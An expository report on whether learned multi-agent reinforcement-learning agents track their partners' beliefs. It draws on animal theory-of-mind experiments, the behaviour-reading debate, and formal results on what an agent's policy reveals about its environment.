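# Do learned agents track their partners' beliefs, and can behaviour alone show it?

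## What it means for an agent to model its partner

Partner modelling means holding information about another agent and using it to choose what to do. For example, a cook who has noticed that a colleague is slow with a knife takes over the chopping, and a guide who knows that a walker has not seen the washed-out bridge calls out before the bend. The cook responds to what the colleague can do, while the guide responds to what the walker has seen and therefore believes. Artificial agents that learn to act alongside others often behave in similar ways, but it is hard to establish by watching them whether they hold anything like information about their partners' beliefs, or only about their abilities.

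Psychologists call the attribution of mental states "theory of mind". Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in a paper on chimpanzees. They called it a "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to get at some bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah attributed to the actor both a purpose (getting the bananas) and knowledge of how to achieve it. They also described a more limited possibility, in which the animal attributes only the purpose and then picks whatever it would do itself in the actor's place. Such an animal would have a theory of what another wants but not of what another knows, and the same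 distinction recurs in research on machines.

### Agents, policies and memory

The artificial agents in this report learn by reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed. A partner is any other agent, teammate or rival, whose actions affect the result the first agent is trained to achieve.

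Usually neither agent sees everything. Researchers call the cooperative version of this situation a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) defines it for any number of agents. With two agents, the world is in a state $s_t$ at time $t$, and each agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i_t = O(s_t, i)$ that shows only part of that state. Agent $i$ picks an action $a^i_t$ with probability $\pi_i(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)$, where $\tau^i_t = (o^i_0, \dots, o^i_t)$ is everything it has observed so far. The next state depends on $s_t$ and both actions, and both agents receive the same reward $R(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)$.

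*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes a local policy as a map from an agent's own history to actions, or to probabilities over actions. This matters for partner modelling because the partner's history $\tau^2_t$ never enters the first agent's policy. The first agent has to reconstruct any information about what its partner has seen from its own history.

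Histories grow long, so many agents compress them. A recurrent neural network compresses its history into a hidden state, a list of numbers it carries from one time step to the next as memory. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained such a network to play Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make soup in a shared kitchen. Their agent updates its hidden state of 128 numbers by $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$ and acts by $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. If the agent carries a model of its partner from one step to the next, the model is in those numbers.

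Designers also have to decide whom the agent trains with. In self-play, it trains with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. The agents adapt to each other and may settle on routines that fail with anyone else. Mon-Williams and colleagues avoided this by training their agent with partners of many different speeds. When the partner is a copy, the agent could also predict it by running its own policy from the partner's position. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, adopts something close to this as a principle, proposing that a machine without evidence about another agent should simulate it using its own thinking process. If the partner has a false belief, this method predicts its behaviour correctly only if the simulation uses what the partner has observed. If the agent uses its own observations instead, it will predict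 a partner who knows everything it knows.

### Two boxes and a key

Suppose an agent and its partner share a room with box A, box B and a locked door. Both earn a reward when the door opens, and a larger one if it opens sooner. Both see the key in box A. The partner leaves, and while it is away the agent sees a scripted event move the key to box B. The partner then returns, entering right beside box B.

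The scene adapts the Sally–Anne task from child psychology. *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a child watches one doll, Sally, hide a marble and leave, and another doll, Anne, take it from its place. The child passes by understanding that Sally still thinks the marble is where she left it. This is a false-belief test, in which the facts and another's belief predict different actions. In the two-box version, the agent has to act on that difference. Its partner did not see the move and will walk past the key on its way to box A, so the agent should fetch the key itself. If the partner had seen the move, it would pick up the key on its way in, and the agent would do better to wait at the door.

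An agent could make a good choice here using any of several kinds of partner model. The simplest represents only the partner's next action, which here is going to box A. That is enough to act well on this occasion, and the agent can predict it just by counting where partners have gone before.

A model of ability represents what the partner can do, such as how fast it walks or whether it can lift the lid of box B. Mon-Williams and colleagues used partners that differed in ability, namely in how many time steps they had to wait between actions on each of two kitchen tasks. An ability model makes the same prediction whether or not the partner saw the key move.

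An agent that correctly models its partner's goal knows that the partner wants the key rather than, say, a lamp on the shelf. The goal alone is not enough to predict what the partner will do. If the agent combines this goal with its own knowledge that the key is in box B, it will expect the partner to take the key from box B, and will wait at the door while the partner searches the wrong box.

Tracking a partner's knowledge is easy to confuse with tracking its beliefs. An agent that registers only that its partner doesn't know where the key is now might expect the partner to search either box. If the agent instead represents the partner's belief that the key is in box A, it can predict that the partner will mistakenly search there. In the notation above, the key's location is part of $s_t$, while the partner's belief about it depends on $\tau^2_t$. The belief stops matching the location when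 the key is moved and the partner's history does not show the move.

Second-order belief is one level further up: it is what the partner thinks the agent believes. The partner doesn't know about the move, so it presumably thinks the agent also believes the key is in box A. It therefore has no reason to interpret the agent's walk to box B as fetching the key, and it may carry on to box A anyway. An agent that modelled this would have reason to add a signal. Premack and Woodruff set such embedded attributions aside, remarking that about four steps of embedding are enough to make humans uncomfortable. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count the levels differently, using "second-order belief" for one agent's prediction of another's belief, which is one level lower than the sense used here.

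### A working standard for belief tracking

Cuzzolin complains that researchers have been building machine theories of mind without any formal definition of one. For the narrower matter of belief, a usable standard has three parts. An agent tracks its partner's belief if it has an internal state that

- (a) varies with the partner's belief when the facts are held fixed,
- (b) guides the agent's own action, and
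- (c) is reached from different cues that imply the same belief.

Part (a) rules out a state that only records where the key is. If two episodes both end with the key in box B, but the partner watched the move in only one of them, the state has to differ between them. Conversely, the state should be the same in two episodes where the key moves to different boxes, B in one and a third box in the other, while the partner is away, because the partner believes the key is in box A both times.

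Part (b) is needed because a network can contain information that it never uses. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen fact out of a network's internal activity. A probe can succeed even when the rest of the network doesn't use that information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) addresses the same problem for a language model's own beliefs about the world, and includes use among its four requirements for a belief-like state, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. One way to test for use is an intervention, in which a researcher alters the candidate state and checks whether the output changes as it would if the belief had changed. In the two-box scene, a researcher could overwrite the state for "partner believes A" with the one for "partner believes B". If the agent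 uses that state, it should then leave the key alone and wait at the door.

Part (c) comes from the long debate over whether chimpanzees read minds or only behaviour. Reading behaviour means responding to visible cues, such as which way another animal faces, without representing any mental state behind them. In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) quotes two leading sceptics, Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, conceding that an animal would be positing a mental state if it could treat behaviours that look different as one class because the same cognitive state produced them.

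An agent can meet (a) and (b) but fail (c). Suppose it has learned a state that records whether its partner was out of the room when the key moved, and it acts on the rule that an absent partner is misinformed. The key ends up in box B in every row below.

| While the key moves, the partner is | Partner believes the key is in | The absence rule predicts a walk to | Belief tracking predicts a walk to |
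|---|---|---|---|
| in the room, watching | B | B | B |
| out of the room | A | A | A |
| in the room, facing the wall | A | B (wrong) | A |
| outside, watching through a window | B | A (wrong) | B |

The absence rule gets a perfect score on the first two rows, because its state changes with the partner's belief while the facts stay the same, and the agent acts on that state. Only the last two rows show that the rule does not model the partner's belief. Even a perfect score on all four rows would not settle whether an agent models its partner, because the agent could have learned four separate responses, one for each cue, with no common state behind them.

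Something very similar has happened with language models. Herrmann and Levinstein report on probes that appeared to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes' accuracy was above 80 per cent on a set of common facts, but fell to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had found something that coincided with truth on the original sentences.

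Part (c) is a matter of degree, since no agent can encounter every possible cue. Meeting it also doesn't show that an agent has a concept of belief. Andrews points out that an animal could group its cues under a non-mental heading such as direct line of gaze, or "detection" if the cues include sounds. For Butterfill, in *Tracking and Representing Others' Mental States*, tracking a mental state requires only some process that depends, non-accidentally, on whether the other individual has that state. Even the absence rule tracks belief in this sense, within limits, but the three-part standard requires more.

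Other researchers use a weaker standard and count any useful adaptation to a partner. By that standard, an agent that gives a slow cook the easier job has a partner model. A player of tit-for-tat, the strategy of repeating the other side's last move, arguably has one too, although Aru and colleagues mention tit-for-tat as a way to earn significant payoffs without inferring anything about the other player's mind. Researchers who study language models make a related distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting what another agent will do or believes) and functional theory of mind (choosing actions that suit the current partner). Useful adaptation may be enough for someone who only wants more soup served, but it can't be used to tell which agents will cope when a partner has a kind of false belief that was absent from training.

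### Built-in and emergent partner models

Some agents model others because a designer gave them a component for the purpose. The best-known ancestor of these designs is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) to predict other agents from their past behaviour. What such a component tracks depends on its training targets. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network learns from correct labels supplied by the environment to output a probability for each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. The network therefore models the partner's goals, but not beliefs such as what the partner thinks is in the pot.

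Oguntola and colleagues trained agents to predict one another's beliefs. Each agent has a layer whose outputs must match facts about the environment, such as which of two landmarks is the target, and these outputs are treated as its beliefs. Each agent also predicts the others' belief outputs, and the smaller its error, the larger the bonus added to its task reward. When a partner's belief is wrong, the correct prediction is that wrong belief. The researchers tested this in a game where a team must keep an adversary from working out which landmark is the target. The team's mean reward rose from 2.21 to 2.76 when its members received the bonus, and the adversary's rose from −15.17 to −14.01 when the adversary received it instead. These are early results from one simple environment. They also leave part (b) open, because the bonus encourages agents to steer towards situations in which others'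 beliefs are easy to predict, and that steering could itself raise reward.

The more recent *ToM2Vec* (2026) uses no labels for particular mental states. Its two agents share the same underlying language model. The partner reasons in text from its private information, and the method compresses the model's internal activity during that reasoning into a short series of vectors. The main agent learns to produce matching vectors from its own information alone, then conditions its reasoning and actions on them. The vectors may mix beliefs, goals and plans. Training rewards only how well the vectors match and does not directly reward success at the task.

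Mon-Williams and colleagues did the reverse, training a cook with no component for modelling others and no training signal except task reward. Any partner model in its hidden state therefore had to emerge because it helped to deliver soup. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) takes the same approach to modelling what another agent can see. It contrasts this approach with ToMnet, an observer that learned from labelled examples, saw the whole environment and never had to act in it.

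With a built-in model, the designer knows where to look and what the component learned to output, but it can still be unclear whether the policy uses it. Oguntola and colleagues worried that their agents might ignore the belief layer and rely on a second channel that carried a compressed copy of the input, so they added a training term to keep information about beliefs out of that channel. With an emergent model, nobody has specified where it is, what form it takes, or even that it should exist. Aru and colleagues stress that reward is the only pressure on such an agent, so it can learn a simpler rule if that rule earns the same reward. They call these rules shortcuts, and the absence rule is one. They add that nobody thinks children acquire theory of mind by doing the Sally–Anne task repeatedly. A child who passes uses an ability acquired elsewhere, whereas an artificial agent may have seen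 its test scene thousands of times in training and been rewarded for the right answer.

Researchers with access to an agent's network can examine it directly. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that every internal value of a language model can be read and precisely altered, and that its memory is easy to reset, none of which is possible with a person. They doubt that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs in such a system. An observer without access to the network has only the agent's choices as evidence.

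## The argument from animal research that behaviour cannot settle the question

Animal researchers can't ask a chimpanzee what it thinks another chimpanzee knows, so they rely mostly on its choices. They set up situations in which an animal that thinks about what others know should act differently from one that doesn't. The best known is a competition for food, and the dispute over how to interpret it produced many of the arguments now made about artificial agents.

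### Competing for hidden food

A dominant chimpanzee takes nearly all the food it can see and reach. *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000) used this fact to test whether a subordinate knows what a dominant sees. The experimenters kept a dominant and a subordinate in two rooms on opposite sides of a third. With the doors raised slightly, each animal could look into the middle room and see the other looking. In the main test, one piece of food lay in the open and another lay behind a small barrier on the subordinate's side, where the dominant couldn't see it. The experimenters then let both animals in.

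Subordinates took significantly more of the hidden pieces than of the visible ones. The subordinates might simply have watched where the dominant was heading and gone the other way, so Hare and colleagues gave them a small head start, which forced them to choose before the dominant came in. In *Chimpanzee social cognition*, Call (2001) describes a further control in which a transparent barrier replaced the opaque one. The preference disappeared, although these chimpanzees had never competed with one another around a transparent barrier. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what others can and cannot see, and use that knowledge when they compete.

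The next experiments varied what the dominant had seen a moment earlier. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, put one piece of food on the subordinate's side of one of two opaque cloth bags while the subordinate watched. The dominant either watched everything, saw nothing, or saw the food put down but missed its later move to the other bag. Subordinates got more food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than when it had watched everything. They also got more when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched with one that hadn't. These results are evidence about tracking knowledge rather than belief. Even in the misinformed condition, which resembles a false-belief test, a subordinate that registered only that its rival didn't know where the food was would have done just as well.

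The original finding proved hard to reproduce. In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) ran eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. In their first version of the barrier test, subordinates again got the hidden piece more often than the visible one, because the rival usually took the visible one, but their first reach showed no preference for the hidden piece. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli argue that only the subordinate's first choice can show what it expected its rival to do. They also placed the food closer together than in the original study, because an early draft they had received gave the wrong distance. The effect is probably real, since Braeuer, Call and Tomasello later found the preference for hidden food again in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*. However, they found it only in some contexts, and the space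 in which the animals competed was critical.

### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that even a perfectly reliable result from the food competition couldn't show that chimpanzees attribute mental states to each other. They accept that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour. A chimpanzee that sees another with pursed lips and bristling hair can class this as a threat display and expect a charge to follow. In the food competition, a subordinate might reason that the dominant saw the food and therefore knows where it is. It might equally have learned that a dominant that was present and facing the food will probably go after it. Replacing the dominant doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since the subordinate can keep track of which individual was present.

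The philosopher Robert Lurz turned this complaint into a method for constructing a rival to any mindreading hypothesis. Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* sets out the method in three steps, which apply to the food competition as follows.

1. State the mindreading hypothesis. The subordinate expects the dominant to go for a piece of food because the dominant sees it.
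2. Identify the observable grounds for that attribution. The subordinate can't observe seeing itself, so it must rely on something it can observe, such as an unbroken straight line from the dominant's eyes to the food.
3. Replace the mental state with those grounds. The subordinate expects the dominant to go for food that lies on an unbroken line from its eyes.

Lurz calls the result a "complementary behavior-reading hypothesis". It predicts every choice the first hypothesis predicts, including those with the transparent barrier, because that barrier leaves the line unbroken.

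The recipe also works on the two boxes and the key. If the agent fetches the key because its partner believes the key is in box A, the most obvious visible ground is that the partner was out of the room during the move, which gives the absence rule. That rule fails if the partner stays in the room but faces the wall, or leaves but watches through a window. Applying the recipe again gives a better rule, that the partner will go to the last place where the key lay on an unbroken line from its eyes, and this rule gets all four rows of the earlier table right. An experimenter could add a fifth row in which somebody tells the partner about the move, but the rule could then be given a clause about telling. Povinelli and Vonk expected this when they wrote that "control will chase control with no end in sight" in experiments that rely on familiar behavioural cues.

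Lurz thought that an experiment on illusions could avoid this problem. In his design, two chimpanzees learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake. The subordinate alone then learns, using toys but never bananas, that a red transparent barrier makes yellow things look orange. In the test, a real yellow banana sits behind a red barrier. A subordinate that understands appearances should take it, expecting the dominant to see it as a fake, whereas one that relies on line of gaze should expect the dominant to want it.

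Buckner replies that Lurz stopped applying his own recipe too early. The visible evidence that an object "looks orange to him" includes the colour of the barrier. An animal could have learned to group yellow objects behind red barriers with orange objects in plain view, and to expect others to behave the same way towards both.

Buckner's larger point is that the same difficulty arises for representations of things other than minds. People recognise cows by their look, their moo and the smell of manure, so a sceptic could insist that nobody has a concept of a cow, only of that bundle of cues. Any theory of representation needs a criterion for when a state represents the thing itself rather than the evidence for it, and Buckner thinks that no experiment can end the dispute until the two sides agree on one. The three-part standard for belief tracking is a choice of such a criterion.

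### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, scientists often prefer the simpler one, but here each side claims that its own hypothesis is simpler. Povinelli and Vonk point out that a chimpanzee that reads minds must first read behaviour, since it has no other evidence. The mindreading hypothesis therefore includes everything in its rival and adds a further step. Andrews, discussing the philosopher Elliott Sober's work on parsimony, describes the sceptics as removing a link from a chain. In the full chain, the dominant animal's behaviour leads to the subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour, then to its beliefs about the dominant's mind, which the sceptics leave out, and finally to the subordinate's action.

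Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, makes the preference for simplicity an explicit premise and notes that the argument would then apply to infants who cannot yet talk, and even to adults whenever they react to one another without reflection or comment. Povinelli doesn't take the argument that far. He and Vonk suggest that humans inherited the same behaviour-reading system as chimpanzees and later evolved a second one that reinterprets behaviour in mental terms. On this view, people can hardly help seeing minds behind what chimpanzees do, so their intuitions about chimpanzees are weak evidence.

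The psychologist Andrew Whiten made the case that mindreading is the simpler hypothesis. An animal that responds to $n$ cues with $m$ behaviours needs $n \times m$ links if it learns each connection separately. It needs only $n + m$ if every cue feeds one internal state, which Whiten calls an intervening variable, and that state controls every behaviour. With four cues (a turned back, a wall, a closed door, darkness) and three responses (approach, wait, hide), the animal needs seven links instead of twelve, and the difference grows as cues and responses are added.

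However, the saving comes from having a shared state, which need not represent anything mental. It could represent line of gaze, or detection in Andrews's broader sense. Call, who took part in the original experiments, also doesn't attribute full mindreading to chimpanzees. He thinks they extract general knowledge about seeing and can apply it to new problems, but that this doesn't require insight into another animal's experience of seeing.

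Sober proposed a way to test for the shared state itself. In earlier work by Alicia Melis and colleagues, chimpanzees stealing food from a person preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Let $T$ be the choice of the opaque tunnel, $D$ the choice of the quiet trapdoor, and $s$ everything the animal can perceive in the two tasks. If it has learned two unrelated rules, then

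$$P(T, D \mid s) = P(T \mid s)\,P(D \mid s),$$

so passing one task says nothing about the chance of passing the other. If a single belief about what the person will notice lies behind both choices, the left side should be larger than the right.

Andrews objects that the behaviour reader Povinelli and Vonk describe has a network of connected regularities, and that group-living chimpanzees will have learned that being seen and being heard both lead to losing food. Such an animal would also show the correlation. Sober's test can therefore count against a collection of isolated rules, but it can't distinguish a shared behavioural category from a mental one. Andrews also complains that both hypotheses, as researchers usually state them, are catchalls without explicit parameters, which makes it hard to compare models of primate choices statistically.

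### Whether the rivals have earned their support

Another response is that a rival hypothesis can fit the data without being supported by them. In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina (2015) argues that evidence for a hypothesis has to come from a severe test, meaning one that would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false. Halina gives the example of a runner weighed before and after a marathon on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The scale reads 50 kilograms both times. This fits both the claim that the runner lost no more than five kilograms and the claim that the runner lost no more than half a kilogram. But it supports only the first, because the scale could not have detected a loss of, say, 700 grams.

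Halina thinks the mindreading hypothesis has passed many such tests. Researchers used it to predict, for instance, that chimpanzees would prefer opaque tunnels, and each experiment could have come out the other way. Sceptics, by contrast, explain the results by positing a rule that links whatever the experimenters varied to whatever they measured. Halina concludes that such a rule can weaken the case for mindreading only if researchers have separate evidence that the animals use it.

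But the scale example can also be used against Halina's conclusion. If chimpanzees relied on line of gaze instead of mindreading, most of these experiments would have given the same results, so they were no better at detecting this alternative than the scale was at detecting 700 grams. Halina grants that the mindreading hypothesis could predict correctly and still be wrong, but considers this unlikely because so many of its predictions have succeeded. That reasoning is fair against an arbitrary collection of rules, but less convincing against line of gaze, a single rule that makes most of the same predictions as mindreading.

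There is separate evidence for a rival explanation in at least one human case. People take longer to count the dots in a picture of a room if a human figure in the picture faces only some of them, and psychologists took this as a sign that people automatically work out what the figure sees. Borg reports that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes replaced the figure with an arrow and found the same delay. Presumably nobody thinks an arrow can see, so anything that directs attention to some of the dots can apparently cause the delay.

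### Learning from one's own experience

Heyes proposed a different kind of experiment in 1998. An animal wears two pairs of mirrored goggles that look alike from outside except for the colour of their rims, and finds that it can see through only one pair. It then meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and may beg from either. Povinelli and Vonk endorse a version with a red and a blue bucket, and add that the cue must be arbitrary and that the animal must never have watched anyone else behave in connection with it. The second step of the recipe is then hard to carry out, because the animal has never seen a red rim predict anybody's behaviour. It can predict the wearer's behaviour from the rim only by drawing on its own experience of wearing the goggles.

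Penn and Povinelli tried this with chimpanzees, using buckets with visors, and found nothing. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues got mixed results in *The goggles experiment* (2015). In their first experiment, 25 chimpanzees learned that they could see through one mask but not another, then watched a masked person turn towards a toy. They looked at the same toy on about 60 per cent of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. In the second, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes in front of a human competitor. Both lids looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the animals had learned earlier that one was a screen that could be seen through from certain angles. They preferred to steal from the box whose lid blocked the competitor's view. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze may be too quick and automatic to reflect what an animal understands, and that chimpanzees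 do better when they compete.

Ravens hide food, and other ravens steal it. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, first showed that ravens finish hiding food sooner, and return less often to improve a hiding place, when another raven can watch through a window. Each bird then learned to look through a peephole to find food that a person was hiding in the next room. For the test, the experimenters covered the windows, opened one peephole and played recorded raven sounds from the empty room next door. No competitor was visible, and the birds had never watched another raven use a peephole.

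Nine ravens completed the test. With the peephole open, they finished hiding food sooner than when they could hear other ravens but all the openings were shut (P = 0.012), and they went back less often to improve their hiding places (P = 0.024). Neither measure differed significantly from when a raven was watching, although the difference in finishing time came close (P = 0.08). Nine birds are too few to establish that the two conditions are the same. The ravens also didn't significantly favour places outside the peephole's narrow view. They made on average 2.78 hiding places outside it and 1.78 inside it, a difference that chance could easily produce. No trial combined an open peephole with silence, so the argument that the peephole alone didn't alter their behaviour rests on the birds never having hidden food near one before.

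Bugnyar and colleagues could also test a rival explanation from a computer simulation. Van der Vaart and colleagues had modelled food-hiding birds whose behaviour depends on stress, with no representation of what others see. According to Bugnyar and colleagues, the stress explanation predicts that birds will hide more food and revisit it more often when a competitor is watching. The ravens instead made fewer return visits to improve their hiding places. Stress therefore does not explain this experiment, though it may explain others. Because the simulation makes definite predictions, an experiment can refute it, unlike a rule written after seeing the data.

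Dogs gave the opposite result to the ravens, in larger samples. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) built two tunnels that looked the same from outside except for their colour. One contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one, and the dogs learned which was which. When 32 dogs wanted to see what a person was doing on the far side, 23 went first to the tunnel they could see through, so most remembered which it was. The dogs then watched the person look into one of the tunnels, towards a bucket at its far end. They tended to look the same way, but no more often when the screen was transparent than when it was opaque.

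In a second experiment, the person forbade 60 other dogs to take either of two pieces of food, one in front of each tunnel, then hid behind a curtain between the tunnels or left the room. The dogs were slower to steal when she stayed, but showed no preference for the food she couldn't see. This may partly reflect the procedure, since a dog could take both pieces and faced no consequences for taking either. Still, in earlier studies dogs had responded to whether a person's eyes were open and whether anything blocked the person's view. Success with visible cues evidently doesn't guarantee success when an animal can rely only on its own past experience, so the two need separate tests.

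Even when an animal clearly passes a test, the result is open to other interpretations. Andrews argues that a chimpanzee that has worn opaque goggles may learn only that the wearer can't do things, so there is no point in begging from one. Penn and Povinelli answer that the animal would have to grasp a general condition that affects whatever the wearer tries to do next, and that this already amounts to understanding something about seeing. In the lecture notes *Nonhuman Mindreading*, Butterfill suggests that the ravens may have learned what a peephole makes possible, and the chimpanzees how a lid looks from the other side. Both are facts about objects, and an animal can use them without thinking about anyone's mind.

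A study of great apes by Fumihiro Kano and colleagues, which Lonardo and colleagues summarise, comes closest to testing belief. One group of apes learned that a barrier was opaque, and another learned that it was see-through from close up. Both groups then watched a film in which an actor stood behind the barrier while someone moved an object. The apes that had learned the barrier was opaque were more likely to look, in anticipation, to where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be. The groups differed only in their own experience of the barrier, and that experience affected what they expected a misinformed person to do.

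### Artificial agents as experimental subjects

Much of this dispute concerns what the animals had learned before they were tested. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, writes that the food-competition experiments were meant to reveal abilities that had developed "by some unspecified means" beforehand. Researchers can record every training episode of an artificial agent and search the record for cases where a partner's position, or the colour of a wall, predicted what the partner did next. If there was such a pattern and using it earned reward, a rule based on it has some of the independent support that Halina finds lacking in the animal case.

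Copying an agent also helps rule out learning during a test. Heyes recounts an experiment in which two chimpanzees learned to trust a person who had been in the room when food was hidden rather than one who had not. The experimenters then kept both people in the room but put a bag over one person's head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees chose correctly more often than not, but they were at chance in the first five, so they had probably learned the new cue during the test. A researcher can stop an artificial agent's training, clear its memory and run an identical copy on every trial, so that nothing learned in one trial carries over to the next. Two copies can also face scenes that differ in a single detail, such as whether the partner was looking, whereas a chimpanzee's choice may be affected by the trials it has already been through.

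Designers often train agents on the same task they later use as the test, which encourages shortcuts such as the absence rule. The chimpanzees in the original food competition had no such training.

Heyes's test would avoid this, and it is much easier to arrange in a simulation than with live animals. In episodes without a partner, an agent could learn that it can see through red walls but not blue ones. It would then meet a partner behind a red wall, and the training record would show that no partner had appeared near one before. If the agent acted as though the partner could see through the wall, it could not have learned to do so from the behaviour of earlier partners. But it might simply have learned to treat a red wall as a gap, whoever is behind it, and Butterfill's objection would then apply to it as it does to the ravens.

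## What can be proved from an agent's policy alone

Some conclusions about what an agent must know follow from how well it performs, whatever its design or training. These conclusions are stronger than any available for chimpanzees, but they concern information about a partner or an environment and imply little about beliefs.

### What a success rate implies

Suppose the two-box scene has two equally common types of partner: those who watched the key move to box B and those who were away. The agent should wait at the door if its partner watched the move, and fetch the key itself if its partner was away. Suppose it responds correctly 90 per cent of the time.

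An observer who knows nothing about the partner starts with one bit of uncertainty about its type $\theta$. Once the observer sees the agent's action $a$, the only open question is whether the agent made a mistake, because the action and the answer to that question together fix the type. The remaining uncertainty therefore can't exceed that of a coin that lands on "mistake" 10 per cent of the time:

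$$H(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The agent's actions therefore carry at least

$$I(\theta; a) \ge 1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

about the partner's type. For an agent that is always right the figure is one bit, and for an agent that does no better than chance the bound is zero.

If the agent acts only on its hidden state, then the hidden state must also carry at least 0.53 bits, because processing can't add information about the partner. If the two types also look alike when the agent chooses, that information must come from earlier in the episode.

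However, an agent could reach the same figure with one memorised cue. Suppose the door was shut in 90 per cent of the episodes in which the partner was away, and open in 90 per cent of those in which it watched. An agent that remembers only the door, and fetches the key whenever it was shut, is right 90 per cent of the time. Another agent might work out what its partner believes but get one choice in ten wrong. Both agents pair types with actions in the same proportions, so any statistic computed from those proportions is the same for both. Success proves that an agent has information about its partner and acts on it, which meets part (b) of the three-part standard and, for these two kinds of episode, part (a). It doesn't show that the agent meets part (c), which requires different cues to the same belief to lead to the same state.

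The same kind of reasoning works for a whole policy. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a fully observed environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. An observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy earns the most reward. There are $m^n$ deterministic policies, and by symmetry each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so the observer gains exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits about an environment that takes 360 independent probabilities to describe. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task even though its policy gives an observer very little information about the environment. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form this information takes inside the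 agent.

### Recovering a world model from choices

An observer can learn much more from the policy of an agent that can pursue many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can reconstruct a world model of the environment from such an agent's policy. They define a world model as an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

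The theorem concerns a goal-conditioned agent, whose policy takes a goal and a history and returns an action. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate $\delta$ for goals up to depth $n$ if its chance of success on each one is at least $1-\delta$ times the best any agent could achieve. The theorem assumes that the policy is deterministic, that the agent sees the current state, and that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, with transition probabilities that never change.

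The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the lid of box B sticks, and opens on 70 per cent of tries. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways:

- step left, then try the lid 25 times and have it open at most $k$ times, or
- step right, then try the lid 25 times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The agent's first step commits it to a bet on either "more than $k$" openings or "at most $k$". The first bet is better when $k$ is small and the second when $k$ is large. The chance of at most 17 openings is 49 per cent and the chance of at most 18 is 66 per cent, so a perfect agent switches to "at most $k$" at $k = 18$. The observer subtracts a half from 18, divides by 25 and gets 0.70. Nobody has to try the lid, because the observer needs only the agent's first step for each value of $k$.

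An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which limits the precision of the estimate. Richens and colleagues show that, if the true probability is $p$, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

Each try uses two sub-goals and the first step uses one, so 25 tries make a goal of depth 51. The bound is loosest for a probability of 0.5. With no failures it gives

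$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{50 \times 1}} = 0.1,$$

so the observer recovers the probability to within 0.1. If the agent has a failure rate of one half, the figure rises only to 0.14. Rare events are a different matter. For an event with a probability of 0.01 and no failures, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a competent agent may know nothing about it.

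Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. With goals of up to depth 50, the average error still fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment tests whether the method can find an existing model. It isn't evidence that an agent built without one would develop it.

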